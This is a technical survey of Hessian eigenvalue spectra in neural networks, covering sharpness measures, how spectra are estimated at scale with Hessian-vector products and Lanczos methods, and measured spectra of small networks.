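# The Hessian spectrum of trained neural networks and the limits of single sharpness numbers

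## What the Hessian is and how one number can summarise it

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the point that training has reached, and so how steeply the loss climbs when the parameters move a little in each direction. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one direction, and the full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Researchers study the spectrum to understand why training runs stay stable or diverge, and whether flat solutions do better on new data than sharp ones. Most of that work compresses the spectrum into a single number, a "sharpness". Several such numbers are in use, and they can give very different assessments of how sharp the same network is.

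### From the loss to its curvature

A network computes a function f(x, θ) of an input x, where θ is the list of its P parameters. For each of N training examples, a loss function ℓ measures how far the output lies from the right answer y. The training loss is the average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)

Two loss functions cover most cases. Squared error, ½(f − y)², suits predicting quantities. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, is the usual choice for classification and language models.

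The gradient g is the list of the P first derivatives of L. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly subtracting g times a small number, the learning rate, from θ. The Hessian H is a P × P table. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. A network with a million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

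For a smooth loss, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. It therefore has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_P, which are directions that H only scales. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues λᵢ, so Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. If vᵢ has length one, λᵢ is the second derivative of the loss along vᵢ. The loss curves upwards along vᵢ when λᵢ is positive and downwards when it is negative.

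The eigenvalues matter because of the second-order Taylor expansion. For a small step δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum the gradient is zero and only the last term remains. If cᵢ is the component of the step along vᵢ, the loss rises by about

½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_Pc_P²)

A step of length r along one eigenvector therefore changes the loss by ½λᵢr², to second order. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, use this to find directions in which a network's weights can move while its outputs stay almost the same. They also warn that a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero can still change the loss through the higher-order terms that the expansion omits. For example, the one-parameter losses θ⁴ and 0 both have second derivative zero at θ = 0, but only θ⁴ rises away from that point.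 A minimum whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues is called degenerate, and second derivatives alone do not determine how the loss behaves near it.

A list of a million eigenvalues is unreadable, so researchers plot the spectral density instead. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, writes this density as a sum of spikes, one at each eigenvalue, each with weight 1/P, where P is the number of eigenvalues. The area under the density between two values is then the fraction of eigenvalues between them. Ten eigenvalues out of a million therefore account for an area of 0.00001, which is invisible on the plot unless the vertical axis is logarithmic.

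### The two parts of the Hessian

Curvature in the training loss has two origins: the loss function bends as the output changes, and the output bends as the parameters change. The chain rule separates them. For a network with one output and a single training example, the first derivative is

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = ℓ′(f) · ∂f/∂θᵢ

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two terms:

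∂²ℓ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = ℓ″(f) · ∂f/∂θᵢ · ∂f/∂θⱼ + ℓ′(f) · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Averaging over the examples turns this into H = G + R, with

G = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ″ₙ ∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ and R = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ′ₙ ∇²fₙ

With several outputs, a small matrix of second derivatives replaces ℓ″, and R also sums over the outputs. G is the Gauss–Newton term, named after an old algorithm for least-squares problems that uses G in place of the Hessian. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, credit Schraudolph (2002) with the extension to other losses. R is called the residual term here because ℓ′ is the residual f − y for squared error. Other papers name it differently. Papyan writes it as H, and *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) uses the name "Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix", while noting that earlier theoretical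 work calls it the "functional Hessian" and that many studies omit R altogether.

For any direction v, the curvature vᵀGv is the average of ℓ″(∇f · v)². This cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For such losses, any negative curvature in H must come from R. The only derivatives of the network in G are first derivatives, and G equals the Hessian that the loss would have if we replaced the network with its linear approximation at θ. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) uses the same split in training language models, and describes G as keeping the curvature of the loss function while dropping that of the model.

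R vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. With squared error, an exact fit means f = y on each example, so each ℓ′ is zero and the Hessian equals G, whatever the network's own curvature. If the fit is approximate, the Hessian approximately equals G, and Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference in terms of the total size of the residuals. Fitting every example exactly is a stricter condition than being at a minimum, which only requires the gradients of the separate examples to average to zero. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states the condition as an optimal prediction for each training case separately.

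With cross-entropy loss, no finite parameters fit the data exactly, because the probability of the right answer approaches 1 only as the outputs grow without limit. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the top eigenvalue of the whole Hessian goes to zero in that limit, so G shrinks along with R. With two classes and probability p on the right one, the weight ℓ″ in G is p(1 − p) and the weight ℓ′ in R has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.01. Because the two weights shrink together, a good fit makes R small, but not necessarily small relative to G.

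Measurements on older networks gave mixed results. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues reported that G approximates the Hessian better as training goes on, in networks with some thousands of parameters. Papyan then found that in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, R was never negligible compared with G and sometimes exceeded it. So although H and G are provably equal in an ideal case, it is risky to assume they are equal for a trained classifier.

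The split also depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. In an extreme example from Kunstner and colleagues, the whole network counts as part of the loss, and G becomes the full Hessian. Schraudolph recommends putting the final softmax (the step that turns outputs into probabilities) into the loss. Martens explains this recommendation, and most later work follows it.

### A network with two weights

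The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity, so that f = abx with weights a and b. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with target y = 1, and squared error. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies training on this model with a general loss function in place of squared error. The output ab has first derivatives b and a, and its only non-zero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1. Substituting these into the formulas for G and R, the Hessian is

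[[b², ab], [ab, a²]] + (ab − 1) [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The first matrix, G, has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, and the second, R, has eigenvalues ab − 1 and 1 − ab.

R is present here, even though the output is linear in each weight separately, because weights in different layers multiply one another and the product ab has curvature. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so applying one to the hidden unit would not change the calculation as long as b is positive. The example therefore contradicts Martens's argument that, because ReLU units have no curvature of their own, the Hessian of a ReLU network equals G wherever the Hessian exists.

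At a = b = 0, the gradient and G are both zero, so the Hessian equals R, which has eigenvalues 1 and −1. This point is a saddle because the loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they take opposite signs.

The minima are the points where ab = 1, which form a hyperbola. R is zero there, so the eigenvalues at any minimum are a² + b² and 0. Gan proves more generally that the trace and the top eigenvalue at a minimum both equal (a² + b²) times the second derivative of the loss function. The eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which points up the walls of the valley, and the eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which points along its floor. Every minimum is degenerate because the loss does not change along the hyperbola.

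The quadratic approximation is good near a = b = 1, where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives ab = 1.21 and a loss of 0.022, where the approximation predicts 0.020. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1, a step of the same length, gives ab = 0.99 and a loss of 0.00005, where the approximation predicts exactly zero. This small loss is a fourth-order term that arises because the hyperbola curves away from its tangent. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 the network computes the same function as at a = b = 1, but its top eigenvalue is 100.01, which is central to the dispute over reparametrisation.

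### The common summaries

Sharpness has no single definition. Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) point this out in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, then prove that one family of formulas can reproduce any continuous function of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In practice, researchers mostly use a handful of these functions.

The top eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest curvature in any direction. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, call it the most commonly studied measure. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H, so it can be computed without finding the eigenvalues. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the determinant is their product.

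Away from a minimum, the trace can mislead because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. In the two-weight model, it is zero at the origin, a saddle where the loss curves up in one direction and down in another. Tahmasebi and colleagues make this point with a similar saddle, and it is one of their reasons for preferring the Frobenius norm, which is √2 at the origin of the two-weight model. The determinant is zero whenever any eigenvalue is zero, so it cannot distinguish one degenerate minimum from another. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore multiply only the non-zero eigenvalues. At the minima of the two-weight model, that product is a² + b², the same as the trace and the top eigenvalue.

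Other measures skip the Hessian and ask how much the loss rises within a distance r of the solution. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, define a worst-case version and an average version:

worst case: the largest value of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all steps δ of length at most r

average: the mean of L(θ + ru) − L(θ) over random directions u of length one

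At a minimum, the worst step of small length r points along the Hessian's top eigenvector and raises the loss by ½λ_max r². A step of the same length in a random direction raises it on average by r² times the trace divided by 2P, because the squares of a unit vector's P components add up to 1 and so, by symmetry, each averages 1/P. Wen and colleagues prove that, in training, minimising the worst-case loss as r shrinks selects the minimum with the lowest top eigenvalue, while minimising the average loss selects the one with the lowest trace.

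At larger r, these measures differ from what the Hessian predicts. In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, the quadratic approximation gives a worst-case increase of r². The true increase is 0.0107 instead of 0.01 for r = 0.1, but 1.83 instead of 1 for r = 1. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats finite-distance versions of the trace and the top eigenvalue as separate measures, even though they converge to the Hessian quantities (up to a constant factor) as the distance shrinks. The paper computes all of these measures on a Hessian rescaled by the size of each weight.

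Sharpness also depends on how distance between weights is measured. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) compares the usual Euclidean ball with one that limits how far each layer's weight matrix can change in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The step that raises the loss most depends on which ball is used, and the top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian corresponds only to the worst step in the Euclidean ball.

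### Two spectra with the same trace

A single number can leave out large differences between Hessian spectra. Suppose two networks with a million parameters each are at minima where the quadratic approximation holds exactly. At the first minimum, ten eigenvalues equal 100 and the other 999,990 equal 0.001. At the second, every eigenvalue equals 0.002. Trained networks resemble the first, which is strongly anisotropic, meaning that its curvature differs greatly between directions.

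| Summary | Ten eigenvalues of 100, the rest 0.001 | Every eigenvalue 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1,999.99 | 2,000 |
| Average loss increase, step of length r | 0.001r² | 0.001r² |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 0.002 |
| Worst loss increase, step of length r | 50r² | 0.001r² |
| Frobenius norm | 316 | 2 |
| Determinant | about 10^(−2,999,950) | about 10^(−2,698,970) |

The two minima are equally sharp as measured by the trace, and a random step of length r raises the loss by the same amount on average at both. In the anisotropic network, only a hundred-thousandth of the step's squared length lies, on average, in the ten steep directions, but those directions account for half of the average increase. The 999,990 shallow directions account for the other half. The increase in this network varies by roughly a fifth either way from one random step to the next, whereas in the uniform network every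 step of length r raises the loss by the same amount.

The worst step distinguishes the two networks because it raises the loss 50,000 times more in the anisotropic one. Randomly perturbing the weights would have almost no chance of finding that step.

By the determinant, the order reverses and the uniform network is sharper. Its determinant is larger by a factor of about 10^300,980, because halving nearly a million small eigenvalues lowers the other network's determinant far more than raising ten of them to 100 increases it.

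The top eigenvalue alone does not fully describe the curvature either. A third network with all million eigenvalues equal to 100 would have the same top eigenvalue as the anisotropic network, and its worst step would raise the loss by the same amount. But its trace would be 100 million, and a random step of length r would raise the loss by 50r², as much as the worst step.

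## How the spectrum of a large network is estimated, and what it costs

The Hessian H of VGG11, Papyan's 28-million-parameter classifier, has about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill some 3 petabytes at four bytes each. Standard methods for finding every eigenvalue take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, or about 2 × 10²² for this network. Researchers therefore compute a modest number of products Hv, for chosen vectors v, without ever writing down H, and infer what they can about the eigenvalues from these products. *Approximating Spectral Densities of Large Matrices* (Lin, Saad and Yang, 2013) surveys such methods, which physicists use for the energy levels of large systems, and reports that the products account for most of the computation.

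### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

When the parameters move by a small step rv, the gradient changes by about rHv. Two gradients are therefore enough to approximate a Hessian-vector product:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + rv) − ∇L(θ)) / r

This formula is prone to rounding error because it is accurate only for small r, but adding a tiny rv to θ loses digits of v, and subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses more. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) avoids the problem by taking the limit r → 0 analytically. Hv is the derivative of ∇L(θ + rv) with respect to r at r = 0, so it can be computed by adding, for each line of the program that computes the gradient, a line that computes the derivative of its result with respect to r. This is exact apart from ordinary rounding and takes about as much computation as a gradient, with time and memory proportional to P instead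 of P². Pearlmutter notes that Werbos and Møller found the same algorithm independently.

Current software usually uses an equivalent method. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes it and presents an open-source library of the same name. The program computes the gradient g, forms the number gᵀv, and differentiates that number with respect to θ. Since v is constant, the result is Hv. In the two-weight model, gᵀv = (ab − 1)(bv₁ + av₂), and differentiating this at a = b = 1 gives Hv = (v₁ + v₂, v₁ + v₂). The vector (1, 1) maps to (2, 2) and (1, −1) maps to (0, 0), which gives the eigenvalues 2 and 0 without forming H.

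For the full training loss, each Hessian-vector product needs a pass over every training example. Every product must also use the same Hessian, but many networks are trained with random image crops or with dropout, which switches off units at random, and either can change the Hessian between products. To avoid this, Papyan trained without random crops and flips and replaced the dropout layers.

### The top eigenvalue and the trace

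Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector v by H and rescaling the result to length one. After k rounds, the component along eigenvector vᵢ has grown in proportion to λᵢᵏ, so v converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and vᵀHv converges to that eigenvalue. If the second eigenvalue is 0.9 times the first, fifty rounds shrink its component about 200-fold relative to the leading one.

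Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. If the most negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than λ_max, the method converges to the negative one, and finding λ_max takes a second run on H plus a multiple of the identity. To find the C largest eigenvalues together, Papyan multiplies C vectors by H in each round and then makes them perpendicular again. With ten classes (C = 10) and 128 rounds, this takes 1,280 matrix-vector products. Kalra and colleagues propose critical sharpness as a faster-to-compute substitute for the top eigenvalue, since it needs only a few evaluations of the loss.

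The trace needs no eigenvectors. Hutchinson's method draws a random vector u whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes

uᵀHu = Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

Each uᵢ² equals 1, and each product uᵢuⱼ of two different entries averages to zero, so the expected value is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. The standard deviation of one such estimate is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm. For the anisotropic example with ten eigenvalues of 100, this bound is about 447, and the trace is 2,000. Averaging over 100 random vectors, or probes, reduces the bound to about 45, and halving it again takes 400 probes. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of probes. Lin (2015), in *Randomized estimation of spectral densities of large matrices made accurate*, attributes this slow improvement to extracting information from each probe separately.

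### The whole density from a few random vectors

Power iteration discards each vector once it has computed the next. The Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950, gets more from the same products. From a random unit vector q₁, each step multiplies the latest vector by H, subtracts the parts that lie along the last two vectors, and rescales:

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, where αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ

The number βₖ₊₁ is chosen so that qₖ₊₁ has length one. Because H is symmetric, subtracting two parts is enough to make the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones in exact arithmetic. After m steps, the α values on the diagonal and the β values beside it form a small m × m matrix T. Its eigenvalues approximate those of H, usually best at the extremes of the spectrum.

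Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns T into a picture of the whole spectrum. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, set out the method for neural networks. They first replace each spike of the spectral density with a Gaussian bump f of variance σ². The smoothed density at a point t is then the average of f(λᵢ − t) over all P eigenvalues. For a random unit vector u, this average is approximately

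Σᵢ (uᵀvᵢ)² f(λᵢ − t)

since each squared component (uᵀvᵢ)² has mean 1/P. This sum still involves every eigenvalue. Quadrature, the approximation of an integral or a long sum by a short weighted one, replaces it with m terms:

Σⱼ ωⱼ f(ℓⱼ − t)

The ℓⱼ are the nodes and the ωⱼ their weights. Gaussian quadrature sets them so that the short sum is exact for every polynomial f of degree up to 2m − 1, the highest degree that m nodes can guarantee. Golub and Welsch showed in 1969 how to find them. After m steps of Lanczos from u, the nodes are the eigenvalues of T, and each weight is the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector. The last step is to average the resulting curves over several probes.

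The method is much better at locating outliers than at counting how many share a location. The anisotropic example has only two distinct eigenvalues, so Lanczos finishes after two steps with nodes at exactly 100 and 0.001. The number of outliers has to be estimated from the weight at 100, which averages ten in a million but varies by about 45% from one probe to the next. For a single isolated outlier, the standard deviation of the weight is larger than its mean.

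### Accuracy, running time and ghost eigenvalues

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network small enough for its spectrum to be calculated exactly, with 15,910 parameters and 1,000 handwritten digits as training data. With 90 Lanczos steps, 10 probes and σ² = 10⁻⁵, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed densities was 0.0012, compared with 2 for densities that don't overlap. The estimate also included the outliers. For a given probe, 80 steps reduced the quadrature error to 10⁻¹⁴, so most of the remaining error came from using only 10 probes.

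The main alternative, the kernel polynomial method, fits a fixed polynomial to each bump. On the same network and with the same number of products, artefacts hid almost all the detail of the spectrum, because even a polynomial of degree 500 does not reproduce such a narrow bump. Papyan also tried the method and found it "temperamental". *Fast computation of spectral densities for generalized eigenvalue problems* (2017) reports that, for other kinds of matrices, Lanczos can be more accurate when the eigenvalues are very unevenly spread.

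*Linear and Sublinear Time Spectral Density Estimation* (2021) proves that a version of the kernel polynomial method reaches accuracy ε with roughly 1/ε matrix-vector products. Accuracy here is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that eigenvalues would have to move to turn one density into the other. This measure is insensitive to a few outliers. If the top eigenvalue is scaled to 1, moving ten outliers in a million eigenvalues to zero changes the distance by only 0.00001, so an estimate accurate to 0.01 can miss all ten.

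In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues needed about an hour to run 90 steps on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, using ten GPUs of the time. The same number of steps took about 20 hours for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and about three days for the 27-million-parameter Inception V3. A single probe of the ResNet-18 took about half as long as training it, so ten probes would have taken about as long as five training runs.

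The method also used a lot of memory. Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular, and Ghorbani and colleagues corrected this at every step by subtracting from the new vector its components along all the earlier ones. This reorthogonalisation requires storing all 90 vectors, each as large as the network itself. Papyan leaves it out, stores three vectors and needs only one GPU. He says this reduces both memory and time by a factor of M, the number of steps. The memory figure is right, but the time figure conflicts with his own operation count. By that count, a Hessian-vector product takes about NP operations for N training examples and P parameters, and reorthogonalising at step m takes about mP. With 50,000 examples and 90 steps, reorthogonalisation adds negligible time, as Ghorbani and colleagues had said.

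Without reorthogonalisation, Lanczos can find the same large eigenvalue repeatedly, because rounding errors reintroduce an eigenvector it has already found. The extra copies are called "ghost" eigenvalues, and their number doesn't indicate how many true eigenvalues lie there. In Papyan's tests on synthetic matrices, the smoothed density still matched the true one, as expected, since the copies nearly coincide and their bumps merge. Chen, a mathematician at New York University, deliberately omits reorthogonalisation in a form of the kernel polynomial method built on Lanczos.

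Ghosts do more damage in runs with few steps, because each copy uses up a node. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) found several after only 25 steps on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. He advises staying below 20 steps and often uses 10 for the largest models. Even ten steps may be too many. In one ten-step run on a 70-billion-parameter model, one node has a weight of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, about one five-millionth of the average weight per eigenvalue, which makes it hard to interpret as a real feature of the spectrum.

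### Limits of resolution

A Gaussian with variance 10⁻⁵ has a standard deviation of about 0.003. Eigenvalues closer together than that are indistinguishable in the smoothed density, and two bumps of equal height appear as one peak unless their centres are more than about 0.006 apart. Which eigenvalues appear to be near zero therefore depends partly on the width of the Gaussian. A peak at zero could consist of eigenvalues that are exactly zero, eigenvalues of 0.001, or a mixture of small positive and negative ones. In the anisotropic example, the 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.001 would look like zeros, although they supply half of the trace.

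Narrower bumps would help, but they need polynomials of higher degree and so more Lanczos steps. Papyan rescales the spectrum to run from −1 to 1 and sets σ according to the number of steps. With his 128 steps, σ is about 0.005 on the rescaled axis, or roughly 0.3 if the original eigenvalues run from 0 to 100. Large outliers therefore blur the bulk, so he extracts them first and then estimates the density of what remains. On a logarithmic axis he used 2,048 steps, but he still attributes a gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ in one plot to too few steps.

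The problem is more severe at 70 billion parameters. Granziol ran ten Lanczos steps on a DeepSeek model of that size, and one node near zero carried almost all the weight. The node was at 0.0145 with text from Wikipedia and at 0.0000011 with news articles. He leaves open whether it is zero, noting that the smaller value is still about ten times the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic. That standard is too strict, because rounding errors in Lanczos scale with the largest eigenvalue, and the spectrum in the Wikipedia run extends to −82,000. The error bound he quotes is then about 0.015 per step, so both values are compatible with zero. Their effects on the trace would still be very different, since 70 billion eigenvalues of 0.0145 would add a billion to it, and the same number at 0.0000011 only about 80,000.

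Granziol used one random vector instead of averaging over several, arguing that one is representative in such large matrices. This is reasonable for the bulk of the spectrum, where billions of components average out, but not for the weight of a single outlier, which depends on only one component of the vector.

### Models split across many GPUs

Pearlmutter's method differentiates the gradient computation, so the software has to keep a record of that computation in memory. Very large models are usually trained with fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the parameters among GPUs and discards this record to save memory. Granziol avoids this problem in HessFormer by placing whole layers on different GPUs within one machine. The Hessian-vector products remain exact, but only one GPU works at a time. He reports that each product for the 70-billion-parameter model took three hours on eight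 GPUs, and that the whole project used about 1,440 GPU-hours.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, return instead to the difference of gradients that Pearlmutter had set out to replace, in its symmetric form:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

Each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters, and the rest is two ordinary gradient computations, so existing training software works unchanged. On a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters and eight GPUs, a Hessian-vector product took 22.21 seconds, against 89.57 with HessFormer. This fourfold speedup is only a rough comparison because the batch sizes differed (80 sequences against 32). Adding a second machine with eight GPUs made the products 1.8 times faster. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the Lanczos steps added only 1.8% to the time of the products, even with reorthogonalisation.

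The paper describes these products as exact, but they depend on the step size ε. If ε is too large, the formula returns the average curvature over a stretch of the loss instead of the curvature at θ. In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, it gives 2 + ε²/2 along the steep direction, where the true curvature is 2. If ε is too small, rounding errors dominate, because they grow as 1/ε. Balancing the two errors gives a best step of

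ε* ≈ (machine precision × size of the gradient / size of the higher-derivative term)^(1/3)

Granziol and Juarev derive from this a best step between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻¹ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model measured on its own training data, outliers appeared when the step size ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The theory allows ε = 10⁻², but anyone who had used only that value would have concluded that this network has no outliers. Storing the Lanczos vectors in 16 bits instead of 32 made little difference.

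The theoretical and observed ranges for the step size barely touch in 32-bit arithmetic and differ by a factor of at least 100 in bfloat16, although Granziol and Juarev call them consistent. The mismatch probably arises because the theoretical figures assume that the gradient and the higher-derivative term are about the same size. For the best 32-bit step to be 3 × 10⁻⁴, in the middle of the range that worked, the higher-derivative term would have to be about 4,000 times larger than the gradient. That is plausible along steep directions of a trained network, where the gradient is small. The best step therefore depends on the model and cannot be determined from the number format alone.

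The paper's spectrum for its largest model, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, comes from ten iterations without reorthogonalisation and a step size of ε = 10⁻⁴. The same step size gave a stable spectrum on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, but the OpenAI model is nearly a hundred times as large. Repeating the run at a second step size would test whether its spectrum is stable too.

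The choice of data also introduces error, because nobody computes Hessian-vector products over a full pretraining corpus. Using thirty times more data barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, but HessFormer found more outliers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the sample of news articles grew.

### Block-diagonal and symmetry-based approximations

Many practical methods avoid the full Hessian H by assuming that it is block-diagonal, with curvature inside each layer or smaller group of weights but no interaction between groups. The optimiser K-FAC and GPTQ, a method for storing weights in fewer bits, both do this. Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption on Qwen-0.6B, treating each of its 28 layers as a block. They drew a random vector v and computed Hv. For each layer, they set all of v outside that layer to zero, multiplied by H, and compared the two results within the layer.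 If H were block-diagonal, the results would be identical, giving a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. The relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31.

The error and the cosine are consistent with each other. With a random v, the contribution of a layer's own block should be nearly perpendicular to the combined contribution of the other layers, so the squares of the error and the cosine should add up to 1. They do so almost exactly once the spread between layers is included. These figures do not imply very strong coupling between any two layers. If the blocks are of similar size, the figures fit interactions with about half the Frobenius norm of a layer's own block, because 27 such interactions together outweigh it. A random vector reveals this combined effect because it spreads evenly over all layers. An optimiser applies its approximation to gradients, for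 which the error could be larger or smaller.

The paper's second test, on a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, gave a worse result that is harder to interpret, with a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. Granziol and Juarev read this as strong coupling between layers. But here the squares of these two numbers add up to about 1.5, and a relative error above 1 in most layers would require the other layers' contributions to systematically oppose each layer's own. Independent rounding errors in the two products would also produce an error above 1 and a cosine near zero. Computing the products exactly would settle the question and is feasible for a model of this size.

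*Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates curvature from a single gradient, without Hessian-vector products. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the gradient at the swapped weights is the original gradient with its entries swapped in the same way. One gradient therefore gives the gradients at every point that such swaps can reach, and differences between gradients at different points carry information about curvature. Averaging over all the swaps produces a highly structured matrix. For an output layer with 3 × 4 weights, 32 numbers describe this matrix, while the layer's block of the Hessian has 144 entries.

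Using a larger group of symmetries reduces the computation but makes the estimate less local. If flipping the sign of a hidden unit also leaves the function unchanged, 16 numbers are enough, and this choice of symmetries reproduces the curvature estimates behind the optimisers Shampoo and Muon. But the theory approximates the Hessian at the average of all the symmetric copies of the weights, not at the trained weights. Averaging over all swaps makes every hidden unit identical, and including sign flips makes the weights average to zero. Artemev and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the distance to this average point. Their estimate also has no negative eigenvalues by construction, and in its simplest form it matches the true curvature only up to an overall scale. These properties suit an optimiser, which needs a matrix that takes little computation and can be inverted,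 but they make the method unsuitable for measuring λ_max or checking whether a trained network still has directions of negative curvature.

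## What measured spectra look like

Nearly all measured eigenvalues lie close to zero and a few are much larger, in models ranging from networks with 18 parameters to language models with more than a hundred million. Measurements differ on how many large eigenvalues there are, whether a gap separates them from the rest, and how much negative curvature remains after training.

Papyan credits LeCun and colleagues with pioneering numerical studies of the Hessian in *Efficient BackProp* (1998), which used small networks. Sagun and colleagues trace the split into G and R to the same work. They also cite a 1991 paper in which Bottou argued that large eigenvalues can make gradient descent appear stuck in a local minimum when it is not.

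### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for networks small enough to make this possible. For their simplest dataset, they trained ReLU networks with 18 to 434 parameters to tell apart two Gaussian clusters of points in the plane. After training, two eigenvalues were separated from the rest, and adding parameters only added eigenvalues at or near zero. Some small negative eigenvalues remained. The gradient norm was still about 10⁻⁴, so training had stopped near a minimum or saddle without reaching it.

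In 2017 Sagun and colleagues tested how the Hessian spectrum changes when only the size of the network changes. They trained four networks, with 7,960, 23,860, 39,760 and 55,660 parameters, on the same 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The largest eigenvalues, plotted in order, formed nearly the same curve for all four networks. The negative eigenvalues lined up only when each one's rank was divided by the total number of eigenvalues. The largest network therefore had about seven times as many eigenvalues in the bulk as the smallest, but no more outliers. The axes of the two plots run to −0.00007 and 0.08, so the negative eigenvalues were about a thousand times smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones.

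The same paper tested whether the number of outliers matches the number of classes. The data were 2 to 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, one class per cluster, and the networks had two hidden layers of 30 units. Sagun and colleagues counted outliers in three ways: up to the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues, up to the largest ratio between them, and above a threshold placed at the bend in the plotted curve. They varied the activation function (ReLU or the smooth, S-shaped tanh), the spread of the clusters, and the training method. One method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Each cell below gives the three counts in the order gap / ratio / threshold.

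| Clusters | Gradient descent, tanh | Gradient descent, ReLU | SGD, ReLU | SGD, ReLU, covariance × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 / 3 / – | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| 5 | 2 / 17 / – | 6 / 7 / 5 | 6 / 7 / 7 | 5 / 6 / 5 |
| 10 | 2 / 4 / – | 11 / 12 / 10 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 2 / 11 / 9 |
| 20 | 3 / 4 / – | 4 / 21 / 21 | 2 / 3 / 21 | 20 / 21 / 19 |
| 50 | – | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 | 50 / 51 / 49 |

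The threshold count is within one of the number of clusters in 13 of the 15 ReLU runs, the gap count in 11 and the ratio count in 7. Most of the ratio count's misses are too high by exactly two. When the gap count misses, it gives 2 to 4, which means that the largest drop lies among the outliers. The threshold count is the most accurate, but the researchers had the most freedom with it because they placed the threshold after seeing the curve.

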